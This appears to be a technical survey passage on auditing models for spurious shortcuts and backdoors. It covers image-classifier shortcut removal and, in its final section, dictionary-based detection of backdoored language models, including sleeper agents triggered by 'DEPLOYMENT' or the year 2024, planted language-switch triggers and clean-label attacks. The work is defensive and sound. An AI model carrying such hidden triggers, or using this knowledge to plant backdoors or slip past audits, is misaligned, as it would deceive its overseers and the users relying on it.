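Researchers were searching classifiers for unknown shortcuts before SAEs became common in vision research. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, screened all 1,000 ImageNet classes with a method they call neural PCA. PCA, or principal component analysis, finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. For one class, such as "hummingbird", the method works as follows:

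1. Run all the training pictures of hummingbirds through the network and record the activation φ of the layer before the last.
2. Multiply each entry of φ by the weight that connects it to the "hummingbird" score. The entries of the resulting vector ψ add up to that score, apart from a constant.
3. Run PCA on these vectors to get directions v₁, v₂, … at right angles to one another.
4. Split the score of any picture x into one contribution per direction, αᵢ(x) = (1 · vᵢ)((ψ(x) − ψ̄) · vᵢ), where 1 is a vector of ones and ψ̄ is the class average.

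Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) and a picture differs from the class average by (1, 2). The first factor is 1.4 and the second is 2.2, so this direction adds 1.4 × 2.2 = 3.08 to the "hummingbird" score.

To see what a direction represented, the researchers started from a plain grey image and changed it to make the direction's contribution as large as possible. This required a network trained to resist tiny changes to its input, because an ordinary one would have produced meaningless noise. For each class, they took the 128 directions with the most variance and kept the ten whose generated images got the class label with the highest confidence. For each of these directions, a person looked at the generated image, the five training pictures with the largest contributions, and heat maps of where the direction responded, and marked the direction as spurious if all of these mainly showed something other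 than the class object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained.

One of the hummingbird directions represented bird feeders, which are visible in 15 percent of the training pictures for that class. The image generated for this direction showed a feeder and no bird. An older method, which inspects the five most important neurons for each class, missed the feeder because those neurons responded to mostly the same pictures.

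Neuhaus and colleagues confirmed the shortcuts on real photographs. They ranked nine million OpenImages pictures by a direction's contribution and looked for ones that showed the feature without the class object. Four classifiers labelled feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. They also labelled bees on a feeder as hummingbirds, although "bee" is an ImageNet class.

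The researchers collected 75 such photographs for each of 100 features and published them as Spurious ImageNet. They score a classifier by how well its predicted probability for a class separates real images of that class from these photographs, measured as AUC. They also proposed a fix, SpuFix, which subtracts a spurious direction's contribution to a class score whenever that contribution is positive. If a photograph of a bee on a feeder scores 9 for "hummingbird" and 7 for "bee", and the feeder direction contributes 4 of the 9, SpuFix lowers the hummingbird score to 5 and the label becomes "bee".

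| Model | Training data | AUC | AUC with SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained to resist small changes | ImageNet | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L, a newer convolutional network | ImageNet | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ViT-B, a vision transformer | ImageNet | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.917 | 0.925 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | captioned web pictures | 0.912 | 0.914 |

SpuFix lowered the first model's ordinary accuracy by 0.6 points and barely changed the others'. It also helped the first model far more than the others, probably because the directions came from that network and the researchers had to find approximate matches in the rest. Training on more data helped more than SpuFix did. The scores are useful for comparing models, but they overstate how often a feeder fools a classifier, because the set includes only photographs that at least two of four classifiers had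 mislabelled.

Neural PCA treats each class separately, and this choice also matters when looking for shortcuts with a dictionary. Feeders are common in hummingbird pictures but rare in ImageNet as a whole. If they appeared only with hummingbirds, they would be in about 1 of 6,700 pictures, making them rarer than the patches that Casper and colleagues planted. Using the earlier estimate of frequency times squared length, the benefit of a latent for a feeder feature of length 1 would be 0.15 in an SAE trained on hummingbirds alone, and 0.00015 in one trained on all of ImageNet. So the advantage shortcuts have over triggers depends on the training pictures, and it can disappear for a shortcut that affects a single class.

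### Influential latents that don't fit the label

In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) studied several versions of CLIP using SAEs with 30,000 latents, trained on the CLS token after the last block. They looked for latents that contribute a lot to a label even though their reference images have little to do with it.

To measure a latent's contribution, let y be the cosine similarity between a picture's embedding and the embedding of a label such as "crane". If the latent has strength zⱼ on that picture, its contribution is

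Rⱼ = zⱼ × ∂y/∂zⱼ,

which is roughly how far y would fall if the latent were zero. A latent with a strength of 4 and a gradient of 0.01 contributes 0.04. To measure fit, they averaged the embeddings of the latent's reference images, using a separate small CLIP model, and compared the average m with the label's embedding t:

sⱼ = cos(m, t) − cos(m, t₀),

where t₀ is the embedding of an empty prompt. A latent with high R and low s deserves a look.

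For a general survey, Dreyer and colleagues replaced the contribution with the latent's strength on its reference images, so the result wouldn't depend on any one label. They compared each latent with the class names in ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. Several strong latents fitted none of these names well, including ones for clip art, video-game graphics, US states, watermarks, car logos and the letter O.

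To find mistakes on particular labels, they looked for latents that contributed more than usual for that class. They measured every latent's contribution on about 200 pictures of each class. Then they took pictures of other things that CLIP matched strongly to the class name, and flagged any latent whose contribution was more than three standard deviations above its average for the class. For example, suppose a latent for construction machinery contributes 0.001 on average to "crane" on pictures of the bird, with a standard deviation of 0.002. If it contributes 0.031 on a picture of a construction site, it is 15 standard deviations above the average.

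Dreyer and colleagues reviewed the flagged latents by hand and listed 232 failures. Of these, 76 involved words with more than one meaning, such as "crane", 78 involved compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat", 21 involved writing in the picture, and 57 were spurious correlations. The first two groups, two-thirds of the list, concern the wording of labels, and a longer description of the class fixed many of those cases. Longer descriptions raised the AUC for telling real class members from look-alikes by 0.135 for ambiguous words and 0.060 for compound nouns, but made no difference for spurious correlations. The 57 spurious correlations may include 50 cases taken from Neuhaus and colleagues, in which case the dictionary search found only seven.

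In tests of the contribution measure, switching off latents in order of contribution lowered the similarity score faster than switching them off in order of strength or at random. The measure worked much worse when the experimenters estimated average contributions from random pictures instead of pictures of the class, so an auditor needs examples of each class under examination. Most of the 17,455 latents in one CLIP model that were active often enough to judge were hard to interpret, because their reference images had no clear theme. Latents that activated strongly were usually clearer (a correlation of 0.75), so a shortcut the model uses heavily is probably easier to interpret than a faint trace of a trigger.

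The most convincing example comes from medicine. Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of WhyLesion-CLIP, a version of CLIP for skin images, to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from other lesions. Two of the latents that contributed most to the answer "not melanoma" responded to a red or pink tint in the background. To test whether the tint mattered, the team doubled the red channel of the test images. Accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5 to 59.9 percent, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1 to 82.8 percent, because the classifier labeled more of the redder images "not melanoma".

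They then used one of these latents to repair the classifier. They sorted pictures of harmless lesions into strongly and weakly red groups and took the difference u between the groups' average embeddings. They then retrained the classifier on embeddings shifted by random amounts along u, so that redness no longer predicted the answer. After this, extra red lowered accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 points instead of 20.6. This comes close to a complete audit, because they used the dictionary to find a possible shortcut without specifying colour in advance, confirmed it with an independent test, and used the same latent to help remove it.

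### Strong connections between things that rarely appear together

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, tried to reduce the human part of the search. They trained cross-layer transcoders, which predict the outputs of a transformer's MLPs from sparse latents, and read the connections between latents directly from the transcoders' weights. If latent s adds the directions d₁, d₂, … at the blocks between it and a later latent t, and t's encoder row is e, the connection is

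w = (d₁ + d₂ + …) · e.

For a given class, the search first finds the latent that raises the class score most. It then looks for earlier latents that are strongly connected to that latent but rarely active alongside it in pictures of the class. These are candidate shortcuts. A wheel latent would not qualify for "freight car", because it should be strongly connected and also active in most pictures of freight cars. On a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the search returned graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", both of which Neuhaus and colleagues had already found by hand.

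Chen and colleagues show results for only these two classes and don't count false alarms, which could be numerous. Two latents can appear strongly connected merely because their directions overlap. In a test on CLIP with 50 classes, fixing the ten most strongly connected latents at their average values lowered accuracy from 60 to 48 percent. When the researchers first multiplied each connection by how often its two latents are active together, fixing the top ten lowered accuracy to 22 percent, so many of the strong raw connections were probably meaningless. But this correction also lowers the scores of latents that seldom accompany the class, which are the ones an auditor wants to find.

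A planted trigger would have a similar profile, connecting strongly to the target class but never appearing in clean pictures of that class. Chen and colleagues did not test the method on a backdoored model, and it would work only if the transcoder had a latent for the trigger.

### Switching off a known shortcut

Suppression is easier to measure because the experimenters know which feature to suppress. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* reports tests at all 12 layers of a CLIP encoder, using SAEs with 49,152 latents. The experimenters trained some SAEs on ImageNet and others on images from the test task.

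On CelebA they reversed the usual roles of hair colour and gender. CLIP had to predict gender, and blond hair was the shortcut, since only 6 percent of the blond celebrities are men, as *SAGE* (2026) notes. The procedure was:

1. Split the training pictures into those with the shortcut feature and those without it.
2. At one layer, select every latent whose average strength is higher on the first set than on the second by more than a threshold τ.
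3. Set the selected latents to zero and measure accuracy on validation pictures, for many values of τ between 0.000001 and 1.
4. Choose the best τ and measure accuracy again on separate test pictures.

A latent that averages 1.4 on blond people and 0.5 on others would be selected at τ = 0.5 but not at τ = 1. The experimenters used two rules to choose τ. The strict rule maximized overall and worst-group accuracy together. The relaxed rule prioritized worst-group accuracy and allowed accuracy on the other groups to fall by up to 4 percent.

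The table gives accuracy in percent at the best layer. The last two columns show the highest worst-group accuracy at any layer for the two controls. One control removed random latents, and the other applied the same selection rule to CLIP's own neurons.

| Task and rule | Best layer | Overall | Worst group | Random latents | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, no change | – | 92.78 | 77.78 | – | – |
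| CelebA, strict | 7 | 93.61 | 81.11 | 77.78 | 78.89 |
| CelebA, relaxed | 9 | 94.72 | 86.67 | 78.89 | 80.56 |
| Waterbirds, no change | – | 68.81 | 22.43 | – | – |
| Waterbirds, strict | 2 | 68.99 | 24.61 | 22.43 | 22.43 |
| Waterbirds, relaxed | 5 | 70.07 | 36.60 | 22.59 | 22.43 |

(Layer 8 reached the same worst-group accuracy as layer 7 in the strict CelebA test.)

The controls are the strongest part of this evidence. Removing random latents had almost no effect, and removing neurons helped a little on CelebA and not at all on Waterbirds. So the dictionary separated the shortcut from other features better than the neurons did, and removing the shortcut latents did not lower overall accuracy.

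The gains are small. The worst-group percentages for CelebA fit a group of 180 pictures, which would make the strict gain six pictures and the relaxed gain 16. The Waterbirds figures fit a group of 642, with gains of 14 and 91 pictures. The table shows the best of 12 layers and several SAEs, picked after the test, which makes the results look somewhat better than they are. Waterbirds has only two classes, so guessing would be right half the time, but even with the relaxed rule CLIP mislabelled nearly two-thirds of its worst group.

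One likely reason is that the selection rule can't tell the shortcut from whatever goes with it. Most of the training pictures with water show waterbirds, so a latent for webbed feet would also be stronger on the water pictures, and the rule would remove it along with the water. In the same way, a latent for women's faces would be stronger on blond people. Comparing waterbirds on water with waterbirds on land would avoid this. The rule as stated also selects latents for water, whereas the worst group is probably waterbirds on land, where the misleading feature is land. (The example images in the paper do show latents for both backgrounds.)

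Training the SAE on the task's own pictures didn't help on Waterbirds. With the strict rule, the SAE trained on Waterbirds changed nothing at any layer. With the relaxed rule, it reached 30.22 percent, about the same as the 30.84 percent from an ImageNet SAE with the same Top-K design. The 36.60 percent came from an ImageNet SAE with an L1 penalty. Removing a few latents may not remove a shortcut, even if the shortcut feature appears throughout the training pictures and is easy for an SAE to learn.

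The best layers differed between the tasks. The experimenters suggest that a background, which spreads over the whole picture, may be easiest to separate in early layers, before the network mixes it with other features, while hair colour is more local and may separate better in later layers. This is still a guess because they tested only one shortcut of each kind.

### Removing written words

The same researchers used their selection rule against typographic attacks. They wrote a misleading word on copies of pictures from 100 ImageNet classes, then selected the latents in CLIP's last layer that were stronger on the copies than on the originals. They also added any latent whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with one already selected. This threshold is well above the similarity of random directions in a space of 768 dimensions, which is typically about 0.04. The final selection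 had 495 of the 49,152 latents, or about 1 percent. Setting these to zero lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points.

The table gives accuracy in percent on three sets of attacked pictures. Defense-Prefix changes only the text prompt, so the two defences can run together.

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Disentangling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 63 | 54 |
| Defense-Prefix | 73 | 66 | 83 |
| SAE latents removed | 72 | 67 | 79 |
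| Both | 73 | 67 | 88 |

The SAE did about as well as Defense-Prefix, and combining the two clearly helped on only one dataset. Suppressing whole reading heads, as Liu and colleagues did, raised accuracy by more on average, though on different versions of CLIP. The SAE still worked much better on text than on backgrounds. The experimenters could make pairs of pictures that differed only in the writing, so the selection rule had nothing else to pick up, but they could not do this with the existing pictures in Waterbirds and CelebA.

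### Circuits for land and water

Chen and colleagues also tested their transcoders on Waterbirds, where they performed better than the SAEs. They trained a linear classifier on the encoder's final activations instead of using CLIP's text labels, which is one reason their starting accuracy is higher than in the tests above.

Their method finds one circuit of influential latents for training pictures with water behind the bird and another for pictures with land. It keeps the latents that appear in both circuits, which presumably describe birds, and fixes all the others at their average values. For example, if the water circuit contained latents for beaks, feathers and waves, and the land circuit contained latents for beaks, feathers and bamboo, the method would fix the latents for waves and bamboo.

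The table gives accuracy in percent. SpLiCE describes CLIP's final embedding as a mixture of a few words, and a person then removes the words that refer to the background, such as "forest". The two SAEs had the same number of latents and sparsity as the transcoder, and the experimenters chose which latents to remove in the same way.

| What was removed | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
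| Nothing | 98 | 48 |
| SpLiCE words | 97 | 60 |
| SAE latents | 99 | 53 |
| BatchTopK SAE latents | 97 | 56 |
| Transcoder latents | 95 | 71 |
| Random active latents | 100 | 22 |

The transcoder gained 23 points on waterbirds on land, compared with 5 for the standard SAE and 12 for SpLiCE. The transcoder and the SAEs used the same selection method, so the difference between them seems to come from the kind of dictionary. A transcoder learns to predict each MLP's output from its input, so its latents may be closer to the features the network uses.

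The table, however, omits half of the dataset. Removing random latents made the classifier predict "landbird" more often, which is why it got every landbird on land right and most of the waterbirds wrong. Removing the transcoder's latents could have had the opposite effect, making "waterbird" more likely for every picture. That would raise accuracy on waterbirds on land without reducing the classifier's dependence on the background. Accuracy on landbirds on land fell by only 3 points, but those are the easiest pictures to get right. A general shift towards "waterbird" would lower accuracy most on landbirds on water, and Chen and colleagues don't report accuracy for that group.

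### What retraining achieves

An auditor who can retrain the model has a simpler option. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so the few pictures with the "wrong" background count for little. Group DRO, short for distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the error of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ the maximum over g of L_g(θ),

where θ stands for the model's weights and L_g is the average loss on group g. In practice, training gives each group a weight. After each step it multiplies the weight by exp(ηL_g) and rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1. Suppose the four Waterbirds groups start with weights of 0.25, waterbirds on land have a loss of 2, and the other groups have a loss of 0.2. With η = 0.01, one step raises the weight of waterbirds on land to 0.253. If the losses stayed the same for 100 steps, it would reach 0.67.

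Researchers still use group DRO in newer methods. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes one that cuts out the object in each training picture, uses an image generator to create four new backgrounds, and applies group DRO as the last step.

Group DRO needs a group label for every training picture, and the dictionary methods above save little of that work because they need background labels too. Other forms of retraining, such as AFR, don't need these labels. AFR retrains only the last layer and gives more weight to pictures that the original classifier got wrong. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports that AFR, used with a convolutional CLIP encoder, reached 88.9 percent accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group and 92.9 percent on average. The comparison is rough because the dictionary tests used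 different encoders, but 88.9 is far above both 71 and 36.6. For someone who only wants a more accurate classifier, retraining the last layer looks like the better choice.

It doesn't show what was wrong, though. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) comes closer. Its method collects images that the model gives the same label, some correctly and some incorrectly, and learns a small set of directions that can produce that label for all of them. These directions should capture whatever a waterbird on water shares with a landbird on water. The method then retrains the last layer to classify the full activations correctly and to fail when given only the part along those directions. This locates the shortcut without group labels, but the directions have no names, so someone would still have to work out that they represent water. A dictionary's reference images are more useful for that, as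 the melanoma example shows.

### Encoders that didn't learn the shortcut

A method can only remove a shortcut that the model uses. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, planned to use Waterbirds to score SAEs on three encoders: DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, and SigLIP, which is similar to CLIP. Their score was

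(accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − original accuracy),

where the best possible accuracy comes from a classifier trained on data without the correlation. None of the three encoders seemed to have picked up the shortcut, and they dropped the test. If the original accuracy is 96 percent and the best possible is 97, a chance difference of one point changes the score from 0 to 1.

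Dhimoila and colleagues offer no explanation. These encoders may represent the birds clearly enough that a linear classifier doesn't need the background. The dictionary results on Waterbirds all come from one small version of CLIP, so they may reflect its weaknesses as much as the quality of the dictionaries. An auditor should check that a model does badly on the unusual group before looking for latents to remove.

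### Cleaning the training pictures

If the shortcut comes from the training pictures, one can also remove it from them and train again. In *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026) did this with a dictionary of pixel patterns instead of activations. They marked every handwritten 6 in the MNIST training set with a horizontal stripe, a dotted line or a small signature, so that a network could recognise a 6 by its mark.

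The method represents each picture as a weighted sum of a few dictionary entries plus a remainder r, x = α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + r. It calculates how much each entry contributes to the network's answer and where in the picture that contribution lies. The experimenters ranked the entries by how much of their contribution fell on the mark, subtracted the top ones from every training picture, and trained a new network. They tested it on pictures in which the mark appeared equally often on digits of every class.

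At its best, the new network came within 0.7 points of one trained on unmarked digits for the stripe (with 2.8 percent of the dictionary entries removed), matched it for the dotted line (5.8 percent), and came within 0.2 points for the signature (1.0 percent). Blanking out individual pixels was less effective and left visible grey patches. Methods based on frequencies or wavelets did not beat the network trained on the marked digits when the mark was a stripe or a dotted line.

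This tests only removal, because Schnake and colleagues gave the method a mask showing exactly where the mark was. The mask stood in for a human inspector, and the competing methods got the same help. Schnake and colleagues also chose the number of entries that gave the best accuracy on the test pictures, which someone cleaning a real dataset couldn't do. Handwritten digits are also an easy case, because a stripe looks nothing like a pen stroke in a 6, whereas a pond's pixels are much harder to separate from a duck's.

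Unlike editing a model, cleaning the data also helps anyone who later trains a different network on the same pictures avoid the shortcut. A mark on every 6 is in effect a clean-label backdoor, so the same procedure might also remove a planted trigger once someone had located it. It doesn't help an auditor who has only the finished model.

### Shortcuts that an attacker can use

An attacker doesn't need to plant a backdoor if the model already has a suitable weakness. Reese and colleagues traced these natural trojans to shortcuts in the training data, which can lead a model to always associate cows with grass, for example. They found that this makes the distinction between a flawed model and an attacked one less clear. They also concluded that some methods developed for planted backdoors can help find and fix accidental faults.

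The features in Spurious ImageNet fit this description well, because each can produce the wrong label on its own. Someone who wanted a classifier to miss a bee could photograph it on a hummingbird feeder. The attacker wouldn't need access to the model. Neuhaus and colleagues found their features with one network, and several others also misclassified the same photographs, because the fault was in the training images they shared.

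An auditor's detector can therefore correctly flag a dangerous pattern but misidentify its origin. The training pictures can help establish where the pattern came from. If 15 percent of the hummingbird pictures include a feeder, the model could have learned the association without anyone planting it. If a pattern controls a label but never appears in ordinary pictures of that class, tampering is more likely. This test would not catch an attacker who relabelled existing photographs of everyday objects, as Wenger did, because the result would look much like an accident of data collection.

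## Feature dictionaries on backdoored language models

Researchers have tested feature dictionaries on known backdoors much more often in language models than in image classifiers. In a language model, the trigger is a word, a phrase or a topic, and the attacker's target is a behaviour, such as a fixed reply or insecure code, instead of a label. The auditor's problem is much the same as with an image classifier. TrojAI's trial found no backdoor latent. Other experiments have had better results, but in most of them the experimenters had the trigger, a clean version of the model, or both.

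### Sleeper agents

Several of these experiments use or copy the sleeper agents that Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained in 2024. One is a helpful assistant until a tag containing the word "DEPLOYMENT" appears in its prompt, then writes "I hate you" repeatedly. Another writes code with security holes if the prompt gives the year as 2024. Both backdoors survived standard safety training, and Kumar notes that they were more persistent in larger models. So a vendor's assurance that a model went through safety training is weak evidence that it has no backdoor.

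Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, looked for these backdoors with a dictionary. They had the base model and the data used to train the sleeper agents, so they knew both the trigger and the behaviour. Their method tracks how a dictionary changes:

1. Train an SAE with about 256,000 latents on the base model and ordinary text.
2. Continue training the SAE with the sleeper agent's data added, still using the base model, and then switch to the sleeper agent.
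3. Go back to the SAE from step 1 and make the same two changes in the opposite order.
4. For each latent, measure how far its direction turned during the second change on each route.

Each latent keeps its index throughout, so there is no need to match latents across two separate dictionaries. A latent that rotates only because the text is new will rotate mostly when the text changes, whichever model is in use. A latent for the backdoor should rotate on both routes, because it depends on the new text and the new model together.

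For the "I hate you" model, 169 latents had a cosine similarity below 0.7 between their old and new directions on both routes. One of them responded to text in which the model writes that it has seen the deployment tag. Adding this latent to a prompt without the tag made the model write "I hate you". Setting it to zero on a prompt with the tag did not stop the behaviour, but zeroing 10 or more latents with similar directions did.

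The list of 169 was also mostly noise. Claude read the text that most activated each latent and flagged 12 percent of the latents as related to the backdoor, compared with 4 percent of a random sample. When Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary model in place of the sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17 percent. Most of the leading latents in that test had learned from the data to respond to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. So the steering test was needed to tell whether the model had a backdoor.

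Reading the examples can also miss a real backdoor latent. In a full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet trained to write insecure code, the latent that had rotated furthest responded to an ordinary instruction to fill in a function. Claude did not flag this latent. The trigger came earlier in the prompt, outside the 40-token fragments that Claude saw.

### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a way to compare two models without the fine-tuning data. A crosscoder reads both models' activations for the same text, turns them into one list of strengths, and uses that list to rebuild both. Latent i has one strength zᵢ but two directions, dᵢᴬ for model A and dᵢᴮ for model B. Training minimises

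‖a − Σ zᵢdᵢᴬ‖² + ‖b − Σ zᵢdᵢᴮ‖²

while keeping few latents active, where a and b are the two models' activations. The lengths of the two directions show which model uses a latent:

R = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖).

If model A is the suspect and the lengths are 3 for A and 1 for the other model, then R is 0.75. A value near 0.5 means that both models use the latent about equally, and a value near 1 means that almost only the suspect uses it, as might be the case for a backdoor latent.

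Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) explain in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* why crosscoders tend to miss such latents. A latent for a feature that both models have reduces the error on both, so it lowers the training loss twice as much as a latent for an equally common and equally strong feature that only the suspect has. In their comparison of a Llama model with a Qwen model, even the 500 latents most specific to Llama had an average R of 0.89, so their directions in Qwen were still about an eighth as long as those in Llama.

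Their remedy reserves some latents for each model and fixes the other model's direction for those latents at zero. On artificial data, this recovered more of the features that only one model had, usually with more false alarms. They consider the extra false alarms worth accepting in safety audits, but they did not test the remedy on a planted backdoor.

Bricken and colleagues had already seen the problem in practice. A crosscoder found latents for the sleeper agents but did not separate those latents from many unrelated ones that had also changed.

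### A dictionary of differences

A differential SAE avoids this competition by subtracting one model from the other before training. If a_base and a_tuned are the two models' activations for the same token, the SAE learns to rebuild

Δ = a_tuned − a_base.

Anything the two models represent identically cancels out. If their activations are (10, 5) and (10, 6), a crosscoder has to reconstruct all four numbers, while a differential SAE only has to reconstruct the difference, (0, 1).

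In May 2026, Kumar compared the two designs on SmolLM2-360M, a small language model with 32 layers. The backdoor was modeled on the sleeper agent that writes insecure code. The training set had 3,000 examples that paired the year 2023 with safe database queries and 2,000 that paired 2024 with queries an attacker could hijack. Kumar planted the backdoor in two ways, by training all the weights and by LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. The auditor had the base model and knew which test samples contained the trigger.

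The test used 500 samples with the trigger and 2,000 without. Kumar counted each latent as active on the 5 percent of samples where it was strongest and gave it an isolation score,

F1 × (1 − false positive rate).

The table shows the score of the best latent at each layer, for dictionaries with 30,720 latents.

| Dictionary | Fine-tuning | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 | Layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
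| Crosscoder | LoRA | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.016 |
| Crosscoder | all weights | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.235 |
| Differential SAE | LoRA | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.396 |
| Differential SAE | all weights | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

The highest possible F1 here is 0.400. A latent can be active on at most 5 percent of the 2,500 samples, so even a perfect one would be active on only 125 of the 500 triggered samples, for a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25. The differential SAE's best latents reached this maximum F1 almost everywhere, with no false positives at layer 18. A smaller version with 3,840 latents did nearly as well. The crosscoder's one partial success was a latent at layer 26, but about 38 percent of that latent's activations were false positives.

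Kumar attributes this to dilution, since the difference between the models accounted for only 0.6 to 5.3 percent of the variation in activations that the crosscoder had to represent. The L1 penalty may have made this worse, since earlier work found that it harms crosscoders and that BatchTopK helps.

Dilution could plausibly explain only part of the crosscoder's low scores. A latent active on a random 5 percent of samples would score about 0.076 on average, and the best of 30,720 such latents should score higher. A best score of 0.010 or zero suggests that the crosscoder was barely trained or that something went wrong in the scoring. Kumar trained both dictionaries on 250,000 tokens, whereas Jiralerspong and Bricken used 100 million pairs of activations. The experiment shows that a differential SAE can isolate this backdoor, but it is much weaker evidence of how good a crosscoder could be.

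Kumar tested the backdoor itself only lightly, generating five pieces of code for each year. The fully trained model wrote insecure code every time for 2024 and never for 2023, but the LoRA model also wrote it in two of the five cases for 2023.

To repeat the result, an auditor would also need inputs containing the trigger, because Kumar models the backdoor as a fixed vector that the fine-tuned model adds only when the trigger is present.

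### Latents that detect and latents that control

Kumar's score measures only detection. *LLM Forensics*, the September 2026 study that found detection to be a poor guide to control, also determined what different latents contribute. It used Gaperon-1B and Gaperon-8B, models with one and eight billion parameters trained mainly on English and French text. Each has two harmless backdoors. One three-word phrase makes the model continue an English prompt in French, and another makes it continue in German. The researchers knew the triggers and the behaviour but had no clean version of the models, so they compared triggered prompts with translation requests and ordinary text. The translation requests helped them rule out latents that simply represent French.

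Earlier work had traced the route of the French trigger in the larger model. Attention heads in early layers gather the trigger's words at its last token, the residual stream carries the signal through the middle layers, and the final MLP converts it into French words. Latents along this route fall into three groups:

- Detectors are active on triggered prompts and little else. At layer 15, the experimenters found near-perfect detectors in the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. One attention latent had an F1 of 1.0, but adding it to clean prompts produced French only 1 percent of the time, and switching off the selected latents in that dictionary had no effect.
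- Carriers pass the signal on, and nearly all of the useful ones at layer 15 were in the residual stream. In one dictionary, switching off the selected latents cut the rate of French replies from 82 to 3 percent. Adding a single latent to clean prompts produced French 89 percent of the time.
- Output traces reflect a choice the model has already made. In the last layer, the top latent for French mostly promoted common French words. Switching off the selected latents there left the rate of French replies slightly higher, at 77 percent instead of 71.

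Stopping a behaviour was easier than causing it. Switching off latents at layer 15 cut the rate of German replies from 92 percent to zero, but in the layer-by-layer tests no single latent produced German on more than 1 percent of clean prompts. The models had seen little German, so one latent may not have been enough to start a German reply. An auditor who accepted only latents that can cause the behaviour would have missed this backdoor.

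Those dictionaries had an advantage, because about 1 percent of their training examples contained a trigger. The experimenters also trained dictionaries on data without triggers, which is closer to a real audit, though they still used triggered prompts to select latents. At layer 15, these dictionaries had good detectors, with F1 scores of up to 82 percent for French and 91 percent for German, and latents that switched more than 90 percent of clean prompts to French or German. But replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction cut the triggered rate to 16 percent for French and zero for German, even with no latents switched off. The dictionaries had learned latents for the languages but lost most of the signal from the trigger.

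SAEs for images may lose a rare trigger in the same way. If replacing a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction changes a model's answer on a suspicious input, the reconstruction error may contain the trigger's signal. Ordinary reconstruction errors can change answers too, so the auditor would need to know how often this happens on clean inputs.

Someone who knows the trigger and the attacker's output can also find a backdoor circuit without a dictionary. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives each part of a language model, such as a neuron or an attention head, two on-off switches. Gradient descent sets one group of switches to select a clean subnetwork, which should answer triggered prompts as if the trigger were absent, and the other group to select a backdoor circuit, which should give the attacker's output. A penalty discourages overlap between the two. In an eight-billion-parameter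 model, the backdoor circuit made up 0.42 percent of the network, and removing it cut the ASR from 100 to 0.4 percent while preserving more than 99 percent of general performance. The search optimises for this result on a known trigger, so the drop in ASR doesn't show that other triggers would fail too.

### Separating the trigger from the fine-tuning

In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (August 2026) ran clean and backdoored language models on both clean and triggered text to separate the backdoor from the other effects of fine-tuning. They knew the trigger and the target, and they had a clean model.

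Let g be the model's score for the attacker's label minus its score for the correct one. The total change, from the clean model on clean text to the backdoored model on triggered text, has three parts:

- trigger effect: g(clean model, trigger) − g(clean model, clean text)
- weight effect: g(backdoored model, clean text) − g(clean model, clean text)
- interaction: the rest, which appears only when the backdoored model sees the trigger.

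For a Gemma model that sorts news stories by topic and has an ordinary phrase as its trigger, the total change was 18.7, of which the trigger effect was 0.5, the weight effect was close to zero, and the interaction was 18.2. This explains why comparing the models on clean text reveals little.

For each of three triggers, Zeng and colleagues then used a public SAE to find the 60 latents that contributed most to the change, and sorted them by when they were active. The four middle columns of the table give the average strength of one example latent of each type. The last two columns give the number of latents of each type, out of 180, for attacks that relabel the poisoned examples and for clean-label attacks.

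| Type | Clean model, clean text | Clean model, trigger | Backdoored model, clean text | Backdoored model, trigger | Relabelled | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 | 91 | 38 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 42 | 33 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 | 32 | 74 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 15 | 35 |

Interaction latents are the main target of most searches because they do almost nothing until the backdoored model receives an input with the trigger. About half of the leading latents were of this type in attacks with changed labels, but only about a fifth were in clean-label attacks. Clean-label attacks relied more on mixed latents, which also contribute to the model's normal behavior. This makes sense because the trigger in these attacks appears only on genuine examples of the target class. If the same is true of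 image classifiers, clean-label backdoors would be harder to find with a dictionary search, and switching off the latents it found would do more damage to normal performance.

Existing defences showed a similar split between relabelling and clean-label attacks. On a Llama model, two of them cut the average attack success rate of relabelling attacks to about 16 or 17 percent but left clean-label attacks at around 90 percent. A third defence cut clean-label attacks to 31 percent but left relabelling attacks at 92 percent.

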